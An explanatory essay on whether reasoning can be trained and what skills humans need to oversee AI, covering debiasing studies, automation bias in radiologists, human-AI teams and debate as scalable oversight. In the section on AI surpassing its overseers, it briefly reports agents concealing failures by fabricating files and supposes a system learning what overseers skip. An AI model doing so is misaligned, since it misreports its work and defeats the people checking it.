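Keith stops at a petrol station in Nevada that has two slot machines. An old man who has played them for years tells him that the left one gives an even chance of winning, and that the owners have fixed the right one so that players usually lose. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes. He loses on the left, wins on the right, and concludes that the old man has it backwards.

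Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, used this and similar problems to test whether people could learn to apply the law of large numbers. The law implies that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the whole it comes from. If the right-hand machine pays out on four pulls in ten, a player has about a 21% chance of winning more often than he loses over 15 pulls. Over 500 pulls, the chance is less than 1 in 100,000. So unless the old man is lying, Keith should trust years of play over his own few minutes.

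The same rule applies to a manager who tries an AI system on five invoices, finds no mistakes and decides it is reliable. If the system gets one invoice in ten wrong, there is a 59% chance that it will get all five right.

In the main experiment, 347 paid adults and high school students were randomly divided into groups. One group had a 25-minute session in which they read about the law, watched the experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn, and studied three worked examples. They then used statistical ideas in 64% of their answers, compared with 42% for untrained people. They also used the ideas correctly more often. Another group saw only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example, and did hardly better than the untrained people.

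The worked examples all concerned measurable things, such as sporting results. Yet the training helped just as much with gambling problems and with personal judgements, such as which college a student would like. This is much wider transfer than most brain training has achieved. However, people took the test straight after the lesson, and they knew from the instructions that the law might help with many of the problems, so they didn't have to notice for themselves that it was relevant.

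To remove that hint, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking a statistics course and pretended to be running a survey about sport. They called half in the first week of term and half in the last. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good answer is that an outstanding season is partly luck, so the next is likely to be closer to the player's usual level (regression to the mean). In the first week, 16% gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% in the last. The share also rose from 50% to 70% on a question about batting averages, but the course made no difference on two other questions.

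These students didn't know their reasoning was being tested, so this is good evidence that statistics lessons can affect everyday thinking. But after a term of lessons, most still missed the point about the rookie.

Nisbett writes in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* that the benefits of a short training session also last at least several weeks, even on problems that look very different from the examples. In the experiment he cites, which he and Fong published in 1991, people tested after two weeks did better on the kind of problem they had trained on than on another kind. This difference did not appear immediately after training.

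### What different degrees teach

*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. One question asked whether a 35% rise in sightings of bald eagles in an annual bird count showed that there were more eagles. A good answer would point out that sightings of other birds might have risen too, perhaps because more people took part in the count.

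Psychology students improved greatly on questions like this one and on statistical questions, and medical students improved somewhat less. Law and chemistry students showed no clear improvement. All four groups made similar, small gains in verbal reasoning, so the psychology students' progress probably wasn't just due to growing older. Most of the students the researchers contacted took the second test, so enthusiasm for reasoning tests can't explain much either. But the students had chosen their own subjects, and the final comparison included only 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students.

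When Lehman and Nisbett followed undergraduates in 1990, the social science students made the largest gains in statistical reasoning. In a study at UCLA, students in social and clinical psychology gained more than psychology students in areas such as physiology, who gained little. Gains probably differ by field because psychology and medicine teach people to look for control groups and biased samples, while chemists can usually control their experiments directly.

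Formal logic has been much harder to teach. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on the front has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Few people get this right, and Lehman and colleagues cite research in which even a whole logic course didn't help. Yet most people can solve the same problem when they have to decide which receipts to check to make sure every purchase over $20 has a signature on the back.

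Nisbett thinks statistics is easier to teach because people already have a rough grasp of it. They know that one bad meal may be a fluke, and a teacher can build on that, whereas the rule about the cards seems artificial. The method of teaching also matters. Students who had taken a single economics course were no better than others at ignoring sunk costs, which are past expenses that can't be recovered. But less than an hour of direct teaching about sunk costs did help. When researchers phoned the trained students two weeks later, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, the students still used the rule more than untrained people did.

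### Training against bias

Intelligence analysts often have to judge incomplete evidence, and a US intelligence research agency funded one of the most ambitious attempts to improve such judgements. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either watch a 30-minute video or play a 60-minute computer game about three common biases. One was confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Those who played the game also received practice problems and feedback on how biased their own decisions had been.

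The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% in follow-up tests 8 or 12 weeks later. The videos reduced it by about 19% both times. People also improved on types of problem that the lessons hadn't covered. Still, people who take a test of bias after a lesson on bias can guess what the researchers are looking for. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that such training would help in ordinary life, where nothing reminds people to watch for bias.

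In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this by hiding the connection between the lesson and the test. Business students in Paris could sign up to play the game, in which they investigated a fraud at a drug company. Separately, in one of their regular classes, they worked on a case about motor racing. Each student had to decide whether to race or withdraw at a large cost. One graph seemed to show no clear link between temperature and engine failure. Students had to compare it with a second graph, drawn to a different scale, to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold.

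Among students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the mistake of racing, compared with 72.2% of those who hadn't. That is a reduction of about 19%, the figure in the journal's online abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. (Some copies of the paper say 29%, which doesn't match the percentages.)

The students chose their own training sessions instead of being randomly assigned, and those who trained before the case did slightly better on a short test of reflective thinking. But scores on that test didn't predict who would race. When Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who had trained within three days before or after the case, the difference was larger, at 48% against 73%. All but two of the 318 students in the course volunteered, so it doesn't seem that only keen students took part.

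This is some of the best evidence that a short lesson can change a decision in an unfamiliar setting, although nearly six in ten of the trained students still made the wrong choice. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Of the 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, but that group is too small to show whether the benefit was fading. The researchers also point out in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that this was a single field experiment.

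### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is a particularly demanding test because nobody can teach the answers in advance. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the chances of world events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't.

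Some forecasters were randomly assigned to training that took less than an hour and taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Their scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, roughly the difference between an average of 0.20 and 0.18, where lower is better. The gain was small, but it took very little time and came from questions on many subjects.

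The researchers revised the training over the years, so the result doesn't show that one lesson helps for four years. The volunteers also chose to forecast in their free time and could see how well they were doing. People who have to check an AI's work for their job may be less interested and get less feedback.

### Critical thinking classes

Many schools and universities claim to teach critical thinking in general. In 2015, Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 results from such teaching and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. Huber and Kuncel (2016), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, estimated that students gain about 0.59 standard deviations over a normal college education. But an earlier review, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), found it hard to separate the effect of college from the "maturational effects that occur despite college".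 One small study that compared students with similar people who hadn't gone to college found a benefit of 0.44, and other studies found less.

Intensive practice seems to work better. In argument mapping, for example, students diagram an argument's conclusion, its reasons and the links between them. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers and got individual feedback every week. These students improved more than other students on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, with an effect size of 0.71. The questions weren't about philosophy, so the skill transferred, though both tasks involve taking apart short written arguments. The students had chosen the seminar, and the researchers didn't test whether the gain lasted for years.

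*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports the largest effects. It compared 113 students in a critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, so that students would agree to it. For example, most could see that eating a chocolate bar one day and getting acne the next doesn't prove that chocolate causes acne. For the rest of the term, students had to spot which rule applied in harder cases. If they missed the rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

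In the test, students read about situations such as a fall in crime after a new law, and rated how strongly the facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). By the end of term, trained students had improved on four of the five rules by 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations relative to the others. They showed no clear gain on the fifth, the gambler's fallacy, which few students had fallen for in the first place.

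Sixteen months later, 94 of the 397 students took another test with new questions. The table shows how many points higher the untrained students in this group rated the bad arguments than the trained students did.

| Untrained minus trained, in points | Before the class | End of class | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause from correlation | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
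| Counting sunk costs | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Overlooking better alternatives | −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The advantage shrank for every rule but remained substantial, at roughly 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations (the last column divided by the spread of scores). Trained students had become only slightly more sceptical of good arguments, which matters because a useful reviewer must accept good arguments as well as object to bad ones.

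Gains elsewhere would probably be smaller, for several reasons. Students chose their classes, one of the researchers taught the class, only 28 trained students took the last test, and each rule had just one question. The questions also kept the same format throughout, which may have reminded students to look for a flaw. Florida State University (2026) announced that one class can change how students think "for years", but the follow-up was at 16 months, and three-quarters of the students didn't reply.

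Other attempts have been much less successful. In one cited by Bishop and colleagues, students who learned to draw diagrams of causes were no better afterwards at judging whether a correlation showed causation (*d* = 0.05), and only modestly better a week later (*d* = 0.33). Changing the format of a probability problem had helped people in the laboratory, but it had no effect when Kaplan and Du tried it in a statistics class.

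### Does school make people more intelligent?

The strongest evidence that teaching improves thinking in general comes from ordinary schooling. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Studies of laws that made pupils stay in school longer gave an estimate of about 2 points a year. The benefits seemed to last into old age.

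Two IQ points is only 0.13 standard deviations, but the gains from several years of schooling would add up to more than most brain training has claimed to achieve. Schooling also takes far more work, around a thousand hours a year of reading, calculating, remembering and explaining, so an adult with an hour a week to spare can't expect the same benefit. Many of these activities overlap with what intelligence tests measure, so the result doesn't show that any single subject trains the mind in general. Researchers have only begun to work out how schooling has this effect, according to *How Does Education Hone Reasoning Ability?*

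### Why rules transfer when memory training doesn't

A statistics lesson gives people a rule they can reuse. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the rule is an element that different problems share. A restaurant visit and a baseball season seem to have little in common, but both are small samples of something that varies. Brain training such as the n-back, in which people remember letters, teaches no comparable rule. Learning to program falls in between. AFT's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* reports modest benefits for mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that these come from concepts that programming shares with them.

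A rule helps only if people notice that it applies. Across all the groups in the main slot machine experiment, people used statistical ideas in 75% of the gambling problems but in only 33% of the problems about personal judgements. When they did use these ideas, they used them about equally well in both kinds of problem. Morewedge and colleagues describe experts who failed to apply what they knew. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge, and doctors choose treatments differently when given death rates instead of the equivalent survival rates. Bishop's class may have done so well because students spent most of the term practising how to recognise when each rule applied.

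To reason well, people also need to know something about the subject. In *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025), adults who knew more examples from algebra were better at if-then reasoning about algebra, even after the researchers allowed for their general knowledge of the subject. Teaching people more examples improved their reasoning.

One of Nisbett's problems shows how a general rule could help someone check an AI's work. A slimming club claims its members lose ten pounds in three months, and a nurse finds that those who stayed that long lost an average of 9.7. But 138 people joined and only 81 stayed. If the other 57 lost nothing, the average for everyone who joined was 5.7 pounds. Suppose an AI's summary gives the 9.7-pound average but leaves out how many people joined. A reviewer who has learned about self-selection could ask how many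 dropped out, even if she knew little about diets. To judge whether 5.7 pounds is more than people lose without the club, she would need to know more about weight loss or look it up.

None of these experiments tested people on AI output, but Sellier's method would suit such a test. An employer could teach a few rules to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, slip some flawed AI reports into everyone's normal work two or three months later, and count how many each group caught.

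## Which human skills does overseeing AI depend on?

Overseeing AI takes field knowledge, general reasoning, attention and character, in proportions that vary by task. Practice can maintain knowledge and reasoning, but it does much less to help people watch a reliable machine for hours. Experts as well as novices accept bad advice from AI. Skilled reviewers still catch more errors than unskilled ones, but it is less clear how much their skill will help once AI systems are far better than them at the work.

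### Six tasks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene if necessary. Before that, someone also has to tell the system what to do. The table divides the work further, using the example of a hospital pharmacist who checks the doses an AI system proposes.

| Task | Example | What it mostly takes |
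|---|---|---|
| Stating what is wanted | Telling the system to allow for weak kidneys | Field knowledge and general reasoning |
| Noticing that something is wrong | Spotting a dose twice the usual size, late in a shift | Attention, guided by field knowledge |
| Diagnosing it | Working out that the system read pounds as kilograms | General reasoning and field knowledge |
| Judging work she couldn't have produced | Assessing a plan based on hundreds of papers she hasn't read | General reasoning and field knowledge |
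| Knowing when to trust | Learning that the system does badly with children | General reasoning and some humility |
| Deciding to intervene | Refusing to dispense while a senior doctor waits | Character, backed by authority |

To state what she wants, the pharmacist has to foresee what the system might get wrong unless she mentions it. To notice a bad dose, she has to pay attention and know what a normal one looks like. Gaube and colleagues treat noticing as signal detection, or picking out a faint signal from noise. The overseer must have the right information, see it and interpret it correctly. If the screen doesn't show the patient's weight, even an excellent pharmacist may miss a bad dose.

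Checking work is much easier than producing it for some tasks, but not for others. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, a doctor can check it by looking at the spot. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that checking an AI's diagnosis of a puzzling patient takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently.

Knowing when to trust an AI system often requires records that no individual has. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Whoever combines the results across patients needs statistics at least as much as medicine.

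Intervening takes some courage, but small obstacles can also deter people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people working with an AI's suggestions were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

Mental training could help with much of this. Pharmacy exercises would maintain the pharmacist's sense of a normal dose, and lessons in statistics would help her judge a track record. Practice seems less likely to keep her alert in the eighth hour of a shift or make a senior doctor listen to her.

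### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both jobs need skills that people get little chance to use once the work is automated.

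The first skill is taking over from the automated system. An operator who runs a plant by hand learns to adjust it smoothly, but after years of monitoring he may be no better than a beginner. He has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to pick this up, which someone responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do.

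Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, so they could draw on that experience. Their successors would never have learned those skills, and classroom lessons wouldn't be enough, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only if they use it and see the results.

Monitoring a machine is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't usefully watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. The machine may also mask a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control.

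Lisanne Bainbridge's most serious objection to human monitoring in "Ironies of Automation" applies even to an operator who never gets tired or rusty. The owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does, yet they ask him to check those decisions. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," since he can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

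Bainbridge still recommended training, but trainers can't simulate faults they haven't foreseen, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known failures. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Casner's pilots, who noticed faulty instruments but often mishandled them, fit this account well.

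*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. An agent produces plans, code and messages faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to keep giving it permission to continue. After enough requests, people stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers come to trust that an agent will follow its plan, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

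The three researchers also describe a danger that didn't exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Companies often train AI on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, this training could make the next system better at winning their approval.

They sum up their case as "oversight degrades the overseer", which is stronger than their evidence. Their case relies partly on the disputed recordings of brain activity in essay writers, and the feedback loop is a prediction. Bainbridge blamed lack of practice for the loss of skill, which is less of a problem for reviewers who regularly find errors and learn which ones they missed.

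### Experts follow bad advice too

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked, and gave them a suggestion for each that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

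| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures don't show how often this happens in hospitals, where the AI makes far fewer mistakes and patients' health depends on the answer. But rarer mistakes may be harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews earlier experiments, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and are more likely to with highly reliable systems.

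An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and had an unusually high share of errors, but it suggests that people may search less carefully when a machine has already searched.

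The most skilled readers of medical scans may lose the most from computer assistance. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older cancer detection tool. The tool raised the detection rate of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six strongest by 14.5. Six is a small group, but the result shows how someone could maintain a skill and still fail to use it when working with such a tool.

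People trained to evaluate AI critically can still be misled by its errors. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

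Some of this is the same deference people show to human experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before reaching their own judgement deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A reviewer can therefore guard against this by forming her own view first, but only if she is skilled enough to reach a sound one without the AI.

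### A thousand outputs

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 reports, 20 of which contain a serious error. Two reviewers each check every report. One detects 80% of the errors and the other 50%, and each wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound reports.

| | Detects 80% | Detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 16 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 10 |
| Sound reports wrongly flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 17% |

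The less skilled reviewer lets through two and a half times as many serious errors as the more skilled one. If they are reviewing bridge designs, maintaining the better reviewer's skill is clearly worth some effort.

The weaker reviewer could also catch 16 errors by being more suspicious, but she would flag about 207 sound reports instead of 49. This estimate uses the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, in which the suspicion raised by sound and faulty reports follows two overlapping bell curves. Caution is partly a matter of character, and anyone can decide to be more cautious, but catching more errors without flagging more sound reports takes skill.

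Tests of reviewers therefore have to count both accepting bad AI advice and rejecting good advice, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues. Otherwise a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything. Too much suspicion is a common problem. In an experiment with cadets at the West Point military academy and members of the public, both groups rejected good AI advice more often than they followed bad advice, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Cadets followed bad advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets' lower rate may reflect their training or the kind of person West Point admits.

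### People and AI combined

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). This time AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever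 did better alone, the people or the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, so the doctors who could consult it gained little from access to better answers than their own.

The two reviewers above show how a person can make a good system worse. Suppose the AI makes yes-or-no decisions and the better reviewer reverses every one she flags. She corrects 16 mistakes and creates 49 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to 53. If she instead sends the 65 flagged cases for an accurate second check, only 4 mistakes remain. A person can therefore be a useful safeguard even if she shouldn't make the final decision on every case. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although recalling a healthy woman for another scan does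 less harm than missing a cancer.

The averages also hide some successes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an older model, did better than GPT-4o alone, even though it was better than the average person at the task.

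Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also differ from the others in other ways. If the finding holds up, people may add most by doing the parts they do better than AI, though there may be fewer of these as AI improves.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

AI improves from year to year while human ability hardly changes, so preserving human skill may not be enough to oversee it. In an example from Margondai and colleagues, experts with or working towards doctorates scored 65% on very hard science questions in their own fields in late 2023, while the best AI model scored 39%. About a year later, the leading models had passed the experts. They would have done so even if mental training had kept every expert's skills intact.

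In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) discusses the stronger argument that you should simply accept the judgement of an authority that is reliably more accurate than you are, because mixing in your own judgement will tend to make you less accurate. On this view, human reviewers do more harm as the AI improves.

Better AI also makes mistakes less often. Suppose the number of serious errors per 1,000 reports falls from 20 to 2, but they are so subtle that the better reviewer now catches only half of them. One error gets through instead of four, so people are safer even though she catches one error rather than 16. But with a 5% false alarm rate, she still flags about 50 sound reports to find one bad one, and few people would stay alert in such a tedious job.

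Greater reliability is reassuring only if the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones. People may give a more reliable system more power, so that one mistake does far more damage. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files. If a system learned what its overseers tend not to inspect, its apparent error rate would be a poor measure of its real one.

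Some checking no longer needs human skill. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The day after the models found the proof, it also existed in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its accuracy doesn't drop after half an hour, and an elegant style doesn't affect the result. A person no longer has to follow the argument to know that it is valid, which avoids Bainbridge's impossible task.

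But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts lists of names, and requires only that its output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

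This is the first of the six tasks, stating what is wanted, and it takes knowledge of the field as well as logic. Margondai and colleagues describe how experts had to translate problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could solve them. A year later, another Google DeepMind system worked directly from the problems in ordinary English. AI can now do more of the translation, but a person who wants to be sure that it is faithful still has to understand both versions. There is far less to check than in a proof, because the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter.

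Most oversight can't be reduced to checking a formal proof. An engineer can prove that a bridge design meets a formal standard, but not that the survey of the riverbed was accurate. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair lease or a good policy memo.

### Checking AI with AI's help

People can use AI to help them check AI. One AI can criticise another's work, or two can argue opposite sides while a person judges. Researchers call this scalable oversight because they hope it will let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though they sometimes include problems that don't exist.

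Simple ways of helping people check an AI's answers have had disappointing results. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions, most of which were outside the participants' knowledge. GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Everyone could discuss the question with GPT-4, but half had to read its arguments for both answers first. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

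Recchia and colleagues also re-examined earlier research in which people who talked to an AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Much of this success could have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's. People contributed knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models' knowledge grows. Some had credited skilful questioning, but on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right, perhaps partly because they talked for longer about the harder questions.

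Debate looks more promising. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy made three short statements, and a person with no expertise in the subject judged which copy was right. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with a single AI that argued for one answer made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

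That is a real improvement, but random guessing would score 50%. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, they reached 65.3%. On the same material, GPT-5.2 scored about 85% without the debates and 90% with them. It may have learned many of the facts in training, so its score doesn't show that it is a better judge of arguments. Even so, asking the model would have produced more right answers than polling the human judges.

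Stronger systems also remain harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research that compared four kinds of oversight in games. Debate worked best of the four when the overseer was weaker than the system by a given amount, but all four worked less well as the system got stronger.

### What a person still has to know

Lange thinks people should usually defer to an AI with a well-established advantage over them, while treating its answer as one reason among others. He gives four grounds for not deferring: the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, the AI shows signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

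A person can oversee an AI without being able to do its work as well as it does, but she needs some knowledge and skill of her own. She has to know enough about the field to see that a system tested on adults may be unreliable for children. She has to understand that five correct invoices prove little about an AI's reliability. When two AIs disagree, she has to follow both arguments and notice which one fails to address the question. Teaching and practice can improve these abilities.

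The fourth ground often depends on being present with the patient. The pharmacist may know that a patient has stopped eating because he told her that morning, though nobody entered it in his records. She could tell the AI, and a good system would change the dose. But she first has to realise that it matters, and a pharmacist who hasn't worked out a dose herself for years may not.

AI helpers leave a human overseer with less to find for herself, but they can share a blind spot, especially if they are copies of the same model. Suppose two AIs debate whether a company should sign a lease on a warehouse. They argue in detail about the rent and the break clause, but neither mentions that the site floods. A human judging the debate will decide on those terms alone unless she knows enough about warehouses to ask about flooding.

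## Would enough people train, and would they be the right ones?

Most people probably won't train voluntarily, and those who do may not be the ones who check AI's work. People tend to find mental effort unpleasant, and far fewer Americans read for pleasure than did 20 years ago. Chess and Go are more encouraging, because millions of people still play them even though no human can beat the best machines.

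### Do people like thinking?

In *The unpleasantness of thinking* (2024), David, Vassena and Bijleveld pooled 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks and rated them on a standard questionnaire. The more mental effort a task took, the more frustrating people found it, and the relationship was very strong. It held for people with and without a university education, and for tasks with and without feedback. The only difference the researchers found was that effort felt somewhat less unpleasant in Asia than in Europe and North America.

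In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) replied that the questionnaire measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. Someone can struggle with a badly designed form without thinking deeply about anything. The paper also pointed out that people may not have chosen any of the tasks themselves, and theories of motivation predict that harder thinking feels better when it is self-chosen. That gap is important because people would choose voluntary training for themselves.

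One of the original researchers, quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), had already suggested that people may pursue hobbies like chess despite the effort because they have learned that it brings rewards. On either view, people need some reward to keep training, whether from the thinking itself or from what follows.

People will even give up money to avoid mental effort. In 2013, Westbrook and colleagues offered people a choice between a harder version of the n-back memory exercise and an easier version that paid less, and people often took the easier one. Those with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, were less willing to give up pay. They are the people most likely to train, but they probably already get more mental exercise than most. Relying on AI might also make everyone else more eager to avoid effort, if Liu and colleagues are right that quick answers make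 ordinary work feel slow.

### Signing up and keeping going

Many people who sign up for mental training soon stop. For Owen's brain-training experiment with the BBC, 52,617 people registered, but only 11,430 took both sets of tests and completed at least two training sessions in six weeks. Even fewer people finish online courses. In 2019, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente reported that about 3% of people who enrolled in courses from Harvard and MIT in 2017–18 finished them. Many probably only wanted to look around. Among those who paid for the chance to earn a certificate, just under half finished, perhaps because they were more committed from the start.

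Reading offers longer-term evidence of whether people keep up a mental activity that is cheap, familiar and widely thought to be good for them. In *The decline in reading for pleasure in the US*, Bone, Bu and colleagues analysed one-day diaries from 236,270 Americans aged 15 and over. The share who read for their own interest on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, a drop of more than 40%, according to UCL's *Proportion of Americans reading for pleasure fell by 40% over 20 years* (2025).

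The survey counted magazines, e-books and audiobooks, but probably missed most of the news and blogs people read on their phones, so total reading may have fallen less. AI can't explain much of the decline, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Bone and colleagues cite evidence that Americans have been reading less since the 1940s.

Neither spare time nor encouragement seems to have helped much. The share of people who read didn't rise between 2019 and 2021, although the pandemic kept many of them at home. The National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency, gave more than $25 million to community reading programmes between 2006 and 2022. Over six million people attended an event, but daily reading kept falling. (It might have fallen faster without the programmes.)

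In 2023, people who read for their own interest averaged 97 minutes on the days they read, up from 83 in 2006. Jessica Bone told UCL that this may be a sign of polarisation, with some people reading more while many have stopped. That would fit Graham's prediction of a world split into "thinks and think-nots". But the average would also rise if people who used to read for ten minutes at bedtime stopped and everyone else carried on.

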